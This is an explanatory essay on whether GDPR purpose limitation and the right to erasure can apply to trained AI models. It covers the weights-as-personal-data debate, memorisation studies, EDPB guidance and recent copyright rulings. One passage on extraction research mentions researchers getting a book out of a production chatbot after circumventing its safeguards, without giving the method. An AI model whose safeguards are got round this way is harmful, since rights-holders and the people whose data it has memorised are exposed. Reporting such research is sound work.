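# Can purpose limitation be enforced on what a trained model has learned?

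## What do purpose limitation and erasure ask of a trained model?

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) is the main European law on the use of information about people. It has applied since May 2018, and it also covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Most of its ideas are older. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) explain in *The European Union general data protection regulation* that the GDPR refines a 1995 directive that few companies obeyed because the fines were so low.

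Two of its rules are particularly hard to apply to machine learning. Purpose limitation ties personal data to the purposes for which an organisation collected them. The right to erasure lets people have their data deleted on certain grounds. Both are easy to picture with a database, where someone can check what the database is for or delete a row. A trained AI model consists of numbers adjusted during training, and it is far from obvious what it would mean to delete a person from those numbers, or what would tie the numbers to a purpose.

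### The rules

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and "processing" covers practically anything done with that data, from collection and storage to disclosure and destruction. The controller is the person, company or public body that decides, alone or with others, the purposes and means of the processing. It is responsible for following the rules and must be able to demonstrate that it does. A processor, such as a cloud provider, only handles data on the controller's behalf, and if it starts setting its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that processing. The division matters for AI because a hospital may collect the data, a software firm may train the model and an insurer may use it, and each is responsible for the processing whose purposes and means it decides.

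Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a controller may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may reuse them only in ways that are compatible with those purposes. Scientific or historical research, statistics and archiving in the public interest do not count as incompatible, provided the controller applies the safeguards in Article 89(1).

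How does a controller tell whether a new purpose is compatible? If people have consented to the new purpose, or a suitable law provides for it, the question does not arise. Otherwise Article 6(4) lists five things to consider:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of the collection, especially the relationship between the people and the controller
- the nature of the data, in particular whether they are sensitive data such as health records
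- the possible consequences for the people concerned
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes and keeping the key elsewhere)

The list is open-ended and unranked, so applying it takes a good deal of judgement. Funta and Kohlenz observe in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that sellers rarely collect purchase histories or loyalty-card data to train models, but often seek to reuse them later for prediction. A supermarket that uses purchase histories to forecast how much milk to order stays close to the original purpose and harms nobody. Using the same histories to guess which customers are ill does badly on the link to the original purpose, the nature of the data and the consequences.

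The lawyers Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins wrote in 2016 that purpose limitation "will have to be abandoned". Biega and Finck (2021), who quote them in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, disagree, partly on computational grounds. They argue that in many applications extra data bring less and less improvement, so companies could manage with much less than they collect. Hoofnagle and colleagues stress that the principles of Article 5, which include purpose limitation, continue to apply after someone has consented.

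Under the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR, a person can have the controller erase their data without undue delay if the data are no longer necessary for the purpose, if the person withdraws consent and no other legal ground remains, if the person successfully objects to the processing, if the processing was unlawful, if another law requires erasure, or if the data come from an online service offered directly to a child. The exceptions are broad, covering processing that is necessary for freedom of expression and information, for legal duties and public tasks, for public health, for legal claims, or for research and statistics that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. The controller has a month to report what it has done, and up to three for complex requests. It must also notify everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate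 effort. The regulation lists "erasure or destruction" among the kinds of processing but defines neither, which leaves it unclear what erasure means for a trained model.

Under Article 7(3), withdrawing consent after a company has trained a model does not make the earlier training unlawful. What the company may then do with the model is a harder question, and the answer depends partly on whether the weights are themselves personal data. Under Article 11, a controller that cannot identify a person in what it holds need not gather extra information just to comply, and the right to erasure does not apply unless the person supplies enough information to be identified.

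The right to object in Article 21 applies where the controller relies on a public task or on its "legitimate interests". The second legal basis requires no consent, but it is unavailable where a person's interests or rights outweigh the controller's interests. The person must object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The controller must then stop processing their data unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests or needs the data for legal claims. The right is unconditional only for direct marketing.

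The right to object could soon matter more. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, and on 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, where the member states sit, announced its position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White (2026), in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council wants to keep the present definition of personal data, which the Commission had sought to change. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the Council would also allow companies to train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, with a right to object. The strength of that right is disputed. According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission's draft included an unconditional right to object. The campaign group noyb (2026), in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital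 expropriation" for AI companies*, reads the Council's text as only referring back to Article 21, which would let a company refuse an objection if its grounds are strong enough. noyb strongly opposes the whole change. None of this is law yet, and Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position only in February.

### From records to weights

A model of the kind at issue here is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Suppose researchers want a model that estimates from a voice recording whether the speaker has depression. They start with more or less random weights, feed in a recording, and get a score. They compare the score with the doctor's diagnosis and measure the error. Then they calculate, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger, and they shift each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

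new weight = old weight − η × slope of the error

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the step size. The computer repeats this for all the recordings, usually in batches and often over several passes. After training, the researchers can delete every recording and the model will still work.

An administrator can find and delete one patient's row in a database without changing the other rows. In the model, one patient's recording has shifted many weights by tiny amounts, and each weight combines shifts from many recordings, so there is no separate record of that patient to find and delete.

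A developer cannot erase a person's influence on a model by logging the shifts in its weights and subtracting the ones that came from her data. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and training moves it halfway towards each record. The first record is 10, so the weight moves to 5. The second is 2, so the weight moves from 5 to 3.5. If the first person then asks for erasure, subtracting her record's shift of 5 leaves −1.5, but a model trained on the second record alone would have a weight of 1. The subtraction fails because the second shift started from the weight the first record had produced, so it depended on both records.

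The right correction, 2.5, is easy to work out with one weight and two records, but a real network has millions or billions of weights, and each training step depends in a complicated, non-linear way on all the steps before it. The reliable method is to retrain the model without the record, which is slow and expensive for a large model. Biega and Finck list this among four practical obstacles to applying the GDPR's principles, because in 2021 there was no practical way to remove personal data from trained models without considerable expense and environmental impact. Researchers have since developed a range of cheaper techniques, called machine unlearning, with mixed results.

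### Memorising and generalising

A record can influence a model's weights without anyone being able to recover it from them. A model has memorised training data when someone can extract that data exactly or nearly so. For example, a language model that completes a private person's name with her correct phone number has memorised the number. Training can also teach a model general patterns, such as that people with depression tend to speak more slowly. Many recordings support such a pattern, and it doesn't belong to any one of them.

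To distinguish memorised records from general patterns, we could in principle train the model twice, once with a certain record and once without it, and ask both versions the same questions. If only the first version can produce the phone number, it memorised the record. If both versions associate slow speech with depression, they learned a pattern that doesn't depend on that record. The distinction is not always clear. If only one patient in the data has a rare condition, whatever the model has learned about that condition is largely information about her.

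A model that has memorised nothing can still create a privacy problem, because a company can use the general patterns the model has learned to infer information that people never gave the company. Biega and Finck point to studies that inferred political convictions, sexual preferences and personality traits from social media data that did not state them.

### The depression model

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, build their argument on such a case. They imagine a research group at a public university hospital that wants to predict psychiatric diagnoses from speech. Patients volunteer their medical records and audio recordings because they hope to improve diagnosis and treatment. The project succeeds, and the hospital has a model that detects a disposition to depression or anxiety from a person's voice.

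The hospital then passes the model to an insurance company, which runs it on audio from its telephone hotline and uses the result to assess each applicant's risk. The insurer may even build the model into a larger one, so that the diagnosis affects the premium without ever appearing on a screen or in a file. Alternatively, the hospital shares the anonymised recordings and the insurer trains its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite UK Biobank, which had shared anonymised datasets with insurance providers, as a warning that this route is realistic. On their project's website, they add the example of a company that builds AI systems to evaluate job interviews. Mühlhoff also gave the job interview example to the news site heise online in *AI models: data protection does not prevent abusive secondary use*, and said it was not fictitious.

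In their scenario, they deliberately assume that both the recordings and the weights are anonymous. Nobody can trace either back to a patient, so the GDPR does not restrict the transfer of the model. It does apply when the insurer scores an applicant, because the applicant's voice is personal data. But this gives applicants little protection in practice, because those who refuse consent will usually not get the insurance.

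Whether the technique is a problem depends on who uses the prediction and for what. Biega and Finck mention reusing speech recordings from voice-operated devices to predict the speaker's health as a case where repurposing has benefits. The data and the kind of prediction are much the same as the insurer's.

### Three demands

Now drop the assumption of anonymity and suppose that one of the patients, Anna, hears about the insurer and complains. She might be asking for any of three things:

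- (a) that the hospital remove her influence from the weights
- (b) that the model stop stating things about her
- (c) that nobody use the model for a purpose other than the one she agreed to

These demands rest on different rules, though people often call them all "deletion". Demand (a) is what Article 17 erasure would require if the weights contain Anna's personal data. Demand (b) can also rest on erasure and, where the statements are false, on the GDPR's separate requirement that personal data be accurate. Demand (c) extends purpose limitation from the recordings to the model.

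The depression model only outputs scores, so to illustrate demand (b), suppose the researchers also trained a chatbot on transcripts of the patient interviews. When asked about Anna, it says that she was treated for depression. The quickest remedy is a filter that blocks any answer containing her name. This may satisfy (b) for everyone who uses the chatbot through the hospital's website, but it does not satisfy (a), because the weights are unchanged and anyone who obtains a copy of them can run the chatbot without the filter.

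Retraining both models without Anna's data fully meets (a). But the chatbot may still say that she had depression, because her brother was also a patient and talked about her in his interview. And if Anna calls the insurer's hotline, the voice model will score her like any other caller, because it can score people whose recordings were not in its training data.

Suppose the hospital does everything that (a) and (b) require. If the study had a thousand patients, a model trained without Anna's data will detect depression about as well as one trained with it, so the insurer loses almost nothing. The insurer's use of the model harms applicants, most of whom were never patients at the hospital and so have no records in the training data to erase. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier can therefore assume perfect anonymity and still find a problem. Under that assumption, no one can extract a patient's data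 from the model, so (a) and (b) have nothing to apply to, but the insurer can still misuse the model.

Conversely, the hospital could meet (c) by using both models only for clinical research and turning every insurer away. Anna's influence would still be in the weights, and a member of staff could still ask the chatbot about her.

Even if all thousand patients insisted on (a), it would be a poor way to achieve (c). Removing all their data would leave no model worth selling, but it would also end the clinical research, the one use the patients had agreed to. And a copy the insurer already had would keep working until somebody made the insurer delete it.

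The demands also require different evidence. An inspector can check (b) by questioning the model, although no number of harmless answers proves that the next one will be harmless too. To check (a), the inspector needs to know how the weights came about, or would have come about without Anna, and a few answers from the finished model are little evidence of that. Inspecting the weights doesn't help with (c), because the insurer's copy is identical to the hospital's. The inspector has to find out what the holder does with the model, and that takes records, contracts and somebody with the power to check them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore want the law to attach the purpose to the model itself, whether or not the weights are personal data, and to make developers register with a supervisory authority any models that lend themselves to high-risk reuse.

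## Do a model's weights contain personal data?

The GDPR applies only to personal data. If a model's weights contain none, the GDPR does not cover storing, copying or selling them, and Anna cannot require the hospital to erase anything from them. The hospital would still need a legal basis for training on her interview, and it would still be responsible for anything its chatbot tells people about her.

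Under Recital 26 of the GDPR (part of its explanatory preamble), whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. A stranger can't tell who owns a loyalty card from its number, but the supermarket can look up the owner, so the number is personal data when the supermarket holds it. Weights are a harder case because nobody can read a name off them, and it takes an argument to show that a few billion decimals relate to any particular person.

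### Models as coded records

Lawyers long treated trained models mainly as intellectual property. *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) started the argument that some models are also personal data. It drew on security research into two kinds of attack, model inversion and membership inference. In model inversion, someone who has a model and knows a few facts about a person uses them to infer other facts about that person that were in the training data. Researchers had used demographic details to recover patients' genetic markers from models that choose doses of an anticoagulant. Others had reconstructed faces from face recognition systems so well that skilled crowdworkers could pick the right person out of a line-up 95% of the time. Membership inference establishes only whether someone's record was in the training data, but that can reveal sensitive information about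 their health if the data came from a dementia clinic.

The legal argument rests on an analogy with pseudonymised data. A hospital's coded records remain personal data for the hospital because it holds the key that links them to patients. If a company holds a model and a separate dataset that allows it to invert the model, the model corresponds to the coded records and the dataset to the key. The same company need not hold both, because the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *Breyer* (2016) that data can be personal even if somebody else has the information needed to identify the person.

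Veale and colleagues had doubts about their own idea. They knew of no such attack outside research, and they found it arbitrary that people's rights over a model should depend on a security flaw in it. The insurer's depression model, for example, might be impossible to invert and still do harm. They also saw that some rights are poorly suited to models. If querying a model amounts to consulting everyone's data at once, a single patient's objection might block use of the model for every purpose, which they thought was probably disproportionate.

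### The Hamburg objection

In July 2024, the data protection authority (DPA) of the German state of Hamburg argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, store no personal data.

Its first argument is that a language model holds only relations between tokens, the pieces, mostly shorter than words, into which software cuts text before training. "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the full name is nowhere in the model. The model holds, for instance, that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (which would make *Mühe*, German for effort). That is a fact about German and contains no information about Mia Müller. The Hamburg DPA argues that a relation between two tokens does not point to a particular person or to something that belongs to them, unlike the things the CJEU has held to be personal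 data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers.

By the same argument, a text file would contain no personal data, because it is also a row of numbers, one for each letter, and no single letter is about Mia Müller. The information is in the combination. A language model also uses more than the preceding token to predict the next one. The Hamburg DPA gives the example of "gel", which the model may continue with "ogen" to make *gelogen* (lied) or with "b" to make *gelb* (yellow), depending on the context. If the model assigns a high probability to Mia Müller's actual phone number when the context is her name and street, regularities of the German language can't explain that.

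The authority also argues that weights are not comparable to encrypted text because no key could restore the complete training data. It is true that no key could do this, but the GDPR applies even if only some of the personal data can be recovered. If someone shreds a thousand patient files and one page survives, that page is still personal data.

The Hamburg DPA's second argument is better. The authority accepts that fine-tuned models, which are trained further for a particular task, occasionally reproduce training data, but it doubts that this matters legally. It says a match could be a coincidence. It also points out that under CJEU case law, means of identification count only if they are lawful and take no disproportionate effort. An attack on a language model, it argues, requires expertise, time and access to the training data to check the results, and may break German law. Nasr and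 colleagues put the cost of one such attack in 2023 at 200 dollars. The Hamburg DPA replies that this covers only the queries, and leaves out the researchers' pay and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

How much effort an attack takes is a question of fact, and the answer can differ between models and change over time. So even if the authority was right about the models of 2024, other language models may contain personal data. A long, unusual string is unlikely to match the training data by coincidence, since a random guess at a seven-digit phone number is right once in ten million tries. Researchers need the training data to prove where an output came from, but other people can often check an output without having to obtain that data. The developer already has it, Mia Müller knows her own number, and a stranger can call the number to check it.

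The authority nevertheless advises organisations that run language models to install filters against extraction. The advice is sensible, but it is needed only if someone might realistically attempt extraction.

Under the Hamburg view, people could still request access, correction and erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Anna could insist that the chatbot stop making statements about her, but she could not demand that the hospital remove her influence from the weights. In support, the Hamburg DPA could cite Denmark's regulator, which had compared a model to a statistical report. Other German regulators were less sure. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the authority in Baden-Württemberg noted in October 2024 that numbers which encode data may be enough to identify a person.

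### The European test

In September 2024, the Irish authority, aware that its counterparts disagreed, put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities and issues common guidance. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued that December, contradicts Hamburg's view. According to the opinion, information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, where it is represented in a different mathematical form but is still recoverable and can still relate to a person. A model trained on personal data is therefore not automatically anonymous, and authorities must judge each case individually.

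Some models fail at once because providing personal data is their job. The EDPB gives the example of a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice in order to imitate it. Any other model is anonymous only if two things are insignificantly likely for every person in the training data:

- that someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
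- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

An "insignificant" likelihood can still be above zero. An authority has to consider all the means reasonably likely to be used by the controller or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have the model. The result can therefore differ between an internal hospital model and one that anybody can download and attack for as long as they like. A filter on Anna's name would not be enough, because the EDPB says the assessment must also cover direct access to the model.

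The developer has to supply the proof. Authorities should look at how it selected and cleaned the training data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy (adding noise during training so that no single record can change the model much), and how well the model resisted known attacks. A model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to others. The EDPB considers that an authority may find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance if it cannot confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures. This is a considerable burden for the developer of a large model, which has to show that the risk is insignificant for millions of people, many of whom it could not name. The opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts.

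The test still needs a way to distinguish information about Anna from general knowledge that happens to apply to her. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), released for consultation in July, provide one. For anonymised data in general, they use the same with-and-without comparison described earlier for memorised phone numbers. If an inference about a person works only when her records were included, the data relate to her.

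In one of the draft's examples, which is close to the insurer's case, a bank learns from anonymised loan records that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and applies this to a new applicant who was not in the records. The prediction is personal data about the applicant, but it does not turn the old records into personal data. By the same reasoning, the depression model does not contain the personal data of everyone who rings the insurer's hotline. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier assumed that the law works this way, and the draft supports them.

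The draft is stricter about the people who were in the data. A dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for all of them, and if a few remain identifiable, the controller must treat the entire set as personal data unless it handles the parts separately. Nobody has found a way to handle the parts of an ordinary neural network separately in that sense, so the whole model could count as personal data if even one patient's data can be extracted from it.

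### How much do models retain?

Retraining a large model once for every person in its training data is out of the question, so researchers estimate what it has retained by other means. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, treat the matter as one of compression. A model has memorised a piece of text to the extent that the model makes it possible to store the text in fewer bits. To exclude general knowledge, they compare the model with a reference model that knows the general patterns:

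memorised bits = log₂ (p / r)

Here p is the probability the trained model assigns to the text, and r is the probability under the reference model. If p is smaller than r, the text counts as not memorised. Take Mia Müller's seven-digit phone number. A reference model with no information about her gives every possible number the same probability, so r is one in ten million. If the trained model gives the correct number a probability of one half, it has memorised about 22 bits. If both models give the correct value of 2 to the power of 100, the formula yields zero, because a good model should be able to do arithmetic.

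The comparison also addresses a fair objection to extraction studies, which is that a model's output alone does not prove memorisation. Morris and colleagues point out that someone who tries hard enough can get a language model to output almost any string.

To measure how much a model can memorise, the researchers trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and increased the amount of data until the models could memorise no more. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the stored weights raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83. With real text, the models memorised until they reached their limit, then increasingly replaced specifics with general patterns.

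The figure depends on the set-up. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a similar experiment with random labels gave about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that found about 2 bits with made-up facts. An organisation with little money might train only an adapter, a small set of new weights added to an existing model. Adapters also memorise. The highest figure in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) is 2 bits per parameter, for an adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the adapter's real capacity may be larger.

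At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on some 7 terabytes of text, so it could store roughly one part in two thousand, far too little to archive everything it has read. But 3.6 gigabytes is also enough for more than a billion random phone numbers. A real model needs its capacity for other things, and the estimate is a long extrapolation, since the largest models in the capacity table have only about 7 million parameters. Still, the arithmetic shows why the ratio of training data to parameters, which the EDPB wants developers to document, cannot settle whether a model is anonymous. The ratio gives only an average, whereas the test for anonymity protects every person.

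Memorisation is very uneven. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with freely downloadable weights on 200 books. For passages throughout each book, it calculated the probability that a model given 50 tokens would continue with exactly the next 50. It counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. To reach that threshold, a model must give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average, which almost never happens with text it has not memorised.

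Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost completely. It produced a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter novel from the book's first few words. These were plain text-completion models, without the task-specific fine-tuning that the Hamburg paper associates with extraction.

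Filters on commercial products make such results harder to obtain and interpret. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, extracted about 96% of one book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after circumventing its safeguards. With GPT-4.1, they extracted about 4% before it refused to continue. The low figure is reassuring about what users can extract through queries, but it is little evidence of what the weights contain, because GPT-4.1 could give the same refusal whether or not its weights encode the rest of the book.

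Famous novels are a poor stand-in for data about private individuals, though, because models memorise repeated text more readily. Copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the internet, while Anna's diagnosis may appear only once. In the best-known study of personal data, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names, phone numbers and email addresses of real people. Some of the passages had appeared in only one training document. That can therefore be enough for a model to memorise a passage, but it doesn't mean it usually is.

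### Personal data for whom?

The same weights may be personal data for one holder and not for another. The most important decision on this point, the CJEU's *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), did not involve AI. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes instead of names. Several people who had commented complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

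The CJEU held in September 2025 that coded data are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". The data may not be personal for a recipient if the coding effectively prevents that recipient from identifying the authors. But the SRB still should have told the authors that Deloitte would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. This duty arises when the controller collects the data, so whether the data are personal is judged from the controller's position, and the SRB knew who the authors were. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which the courts interpret in the same way as the GDPR.

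Suppose the hospital removed all names from the interviews before it trained the chatbot, but the chatbot can still be made to describe a violinist from Lübeck who has two sons and suffers from depression. The hospital knows that this is Anna. A software company in another country that receives the weights may have no way to find out. The weights then contain personal data for the hospital, but perhaps not for the software company. A year before the judgment, the law firm VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) similarly suggested that whether a language model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who sees the output.

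The EDPB's draft guidelines narrow this loophole. If the firm is reasonably likely to pass the weights to somebody who may be able to identify Anna, the weights become personal data for the firm too. If the firm only runs the model on the hospital's behalf, whether the weights are personal data is judged from the hospital's perspective. A developer who publishes weights online has to consider very resourceful recipients. The draft lists investigative journalists, criminals and intelligence services among those who may matter, along with colleagues and neighbours, who may know which violinist in Lübeck has two sons.

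The draft also weakens Hamburg's point that extraction may be illegal. The EDPB accepts that one can normally expect people to obey the law, but it would drop this assumption where there is evidence that nobody enforces the prohibition, that people gain by breaking it, or that people have ignored it in comparable situations. A contractual ban does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical protection, so a licence term forbidding users to extract personal data would not make a model anonymous.

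California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, made clear that personal information under the state's consumer privacy act can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". This wording depends on what a system can output, regardless of whether its model stores names or relations between tokens. But a chatbot's filters are part of the system, so a company could argue that a well-filtered chatbot is incapable of outputting a phone number that is still in its weights. That argument would fail the direct-access part of the European test. The California act also excludes much publicly available information, which makes up a large share of what language models learn from.

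### Lyrics and photographs

In November 2025 two courts ruled on what weights contain, both in copyright cases, and at first sight they disagreed.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT produced largely word for word in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court decided for GEMA on this point. It reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so the model had to contain them. The court held that storing them only as probabilities made no difference, because EU copyright law covers reproduction in any form.

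A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of the agency's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself during the trial because it lacked evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in Britain. That left its claim under a rule against importing infringing copies. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible like a model could be an infringing copy, but held that a model is not one if it does not store the photographs.

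Much of the disagreement between the two rulings comes from what each claimant tried to prove. GEMA could show the court the lyrics. Getty argued that producing the weights had involved copying and that this was enough, without contending that the finished weights contained its pictures. The London court therefore did not need to decide how much image generators memorise. Cooper and colleagues found that memorisation varies widely between models and between books, so courts will probably not always reach the same result. The Munich ruling was not yet final when the court delivered it, and in December 2025 Smith allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

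For data protection, the Munich ruling mainly weakens Hamburg's first argument. If lyrics can be in the weights as probabilities, so can a sentence about Mia Müller. But a court applying the GDPR would still have to decide whether the information relates to a person and whether anyone can identify her, questions the Munich judges did not have to consider. The London ruling is even less help to a developer who claims that its model is anonymous, because it rests on what Getty conceded about one image generator.

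Copyright also protects only the wording of a song, so a model that has learned just what the song is about infringes nothing, whereas data protection covers the information itself. If the chatbot reveals Anna's depression in words that appear nowhere in the transcripts, that is still her personal data. Cooper and colleagues note that a copy inside a model may matter for copyright even if there is no practical way to extract it, whereas under the European anonymity test, a record that nobody is reasonably likely to recover does not stop the model from being anonymous.

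## Does the purpose for which data were collected bind the model trained on them?

The compatibility test compares a new use of personal data with the purpose the controller stated when it collected them. Many later uses will fail if that statement was precise, but almost any will pass if it was vague. The hospital in the depression example has a fairly precise purpose, to improve psychiatric diagnosis and treatment. The developer of a large language model usually has nothing so definite, because it hopes to sell one model for thousands of tasks and learns about many of them only from its customers.

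### Stating a purpose for a model with many uses

Funta and Kohlenz doubt that machine learning is a specific enough purpose, though some developers would like to name it as one. People should be able to foresee from the stated purpose what will happen to their data, and machine learning can serve almost any aim. Funta and Kohlenz treat training, validating and applying a model as legally distinct stages, each of which may change the purpose. A shop that collected addresses to deliver parcels pursues a new purpose when it uses them to train a recommender system.

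The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also divides the work into stages. Its *Generative AI second call for evidence*, a 2024 consultation paper, treats collecting web data, developing a model and developing an application as separate purposes, even if one company does all three. The same model might power one application that drafts contracts and another that answers customers' emails. The ICO warns against a purpose as broad as "developing a generative AI model", because a developer that gives only this purpose will struggle to show why it needs particular kinds of personal data. It accepts that purposes are harder to define in the early stages, and asks developers to consider what the model will be able to do and what kinds of application it could lead to. The ICO kept its position after the consultation, in which technology companies and law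 firms were among the main respondents, according to SCL's *ICO responds to consultation series on generative AI* (2024).

When a company reuses old training data to build a second model, the ICO expects it to check whether the new model's purpose is compatible with the original one. A key factor is what people could reasonably expect when the processing began. A company that knows its customers can address this more easily than one that scraped the web, which has to rely on publicity, prominent privacy notices and safeguards.

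In France, the data protection authority, the CNIL, derives the purpose of training from the system's intended use if the developer already knows it. One of its examples is an organisation that collects photos of trains with passengers on board to train a system that measures how busy the trains are. If the developer doesn't know the eventual use, it must state the type of system and the functions and capabilities it can reasonably foresee. The CNIL would accept a large language model "able to answer questions", write emails and computer code, translate, summarise and classify text. It would reject "development of a generative AI model", which leaves out the capabilities, and a model "to identify a person's age", which leaves out the type, although adding "computer vision" would presumably fix that.

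Some of those the CNIL consulted objected that development and deployment are not easy to separate in practice. Its *Summary of contributions* (2024) acknowledges the difficulty but keeps the division, because the initial training of a general model involves the most data. The CNIL's *AI checklist* (2026) repeats the rule about type and capabilities. A 2025 press release, which the National Law Review summarises, seems looser because it lets developers merely illustrate the main potential functions.

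The problem with this approach is that a list of capabilities describes what a model can do, whereas a purpose should state what someone wants to achieve with it. The CNIL also accepts as a purpose the development of a voice recognition model that can identify a speaker and the speaker's language, age and gender. By analogy, a laboratory that publishes a voice model for others to build on could describe it as "capable of detecting depression", and the insurer's use would fit that description. A public university hospital might be allowed to say even less, because the CNIL tolerates less precise purposes in scientific research. It recommends, as good practice, that developers also name the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, any functions they have excluded by design, and the conditions of use. These additions would restrict later users far more than the compulsory part does.

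In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB asks for slightly more context. Even if the developer has not settled on a use, authorities should expect it to explain what it already knows, such as whether it will keep the model or sell it, and whether the model is mainly for research or commercial purposes. A hospital that had written "internal research" could not easily claim later that it had planned to sell the model to an insurer. But the EDPB expressly left the compatibility of purposes out of the Opinion, noting only that Article 6(4) may be relevant to AI models and that authorities should assess whether it applies.

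The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) do not fill this gap. The consultation version, from July 2026, has a single paragraph on purpose limitation, which restates the rule and refers readers to the Opinion, but the Opinion doesn't analyse compatibility.

For general-purpose models whose use is still undecided, the EDPB recommends that developers state the objective, in particular whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and internal or external to the organisation. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* points out that this recommendation is new compared with the Opinion. But it appears in the passage on legitimate interests, and the EDPB distinguishes an interest, the broader benefit a company hopes for, from the purpose of the processing. As a statement of purpose, "commercial and external" would rule out very few uses.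 The consultation closed on 30 October, so the wording may still change.

One example in the guidelines does more to restrain later uses. A company collects voice recordings from the internet to build and sell a voice generator, and does nothing to protect the training data or limit malicious reuse. The EDPB considers that the company cannot rely on legitimate interests. Foreseeable misuse of the model by other people therefore counts against the developer before training starts. The example would not help the depression patients, because the guidelines cover only private organisations that use scraped data, and the hospital made its own recordings.

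Biega and Finck show that engineers can partly test whether a developer keeps to a purpose when the task is narrow. The hospital can plot the model's accuracy against the number of recordings, and once the curve flattens, it needs no more of them for its purpose. Biega and Finck cite a framework by Shanmugam and colleagues that predicts this curve during collection and indicates when to stop. A general-purpose model has no single curve, since more text may always help with some task.

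Biega and Finck see obstacles even for narrow tasks: computer scientists have no agreed way to measure compliance with the legal principles, practitioners lack concrete guidelines, and authorities enforce the law too weakly. Using less data also conflicts with fairness. Average accuracy may hardly change while accuracy for particular users or groups falls much more, and a company that holds no data on ethnicity will find it harder to check whether its system discriminates. The curve shows how many recordings the hospital needs but not the purpose they serve, since it would look the same if the hospital were training the model for the insurer.

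### The depression model under Article 6(4)

Suppose the hospital replaces the patients' names with codes and wants to pass the recordings and diagnoses to the insurer, which will train its own model. The patients agreed only to clinical research. The EDPB notes that the criteria in Article 6(4) apply only to certain legal bases, so a hospital that relied on consent may have to ask the patients again. But suppose the Article 6(4) compatibility test does apply.

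The link between the two purposes is weak. Both projects estimate depression from speech, but the hospital wants to treat people and the insurer wants to know whom to charge more. The context also counts against the transfer. Psychiatric patients speak to a clinic in confidence and often depend on it, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that nobody can assume that people who give their data to a research project expect an insurer to build a risk model from those data. The data are also among the most sensitive kinds. Health data need a separate exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, so passing the compatibility test would not be enough.

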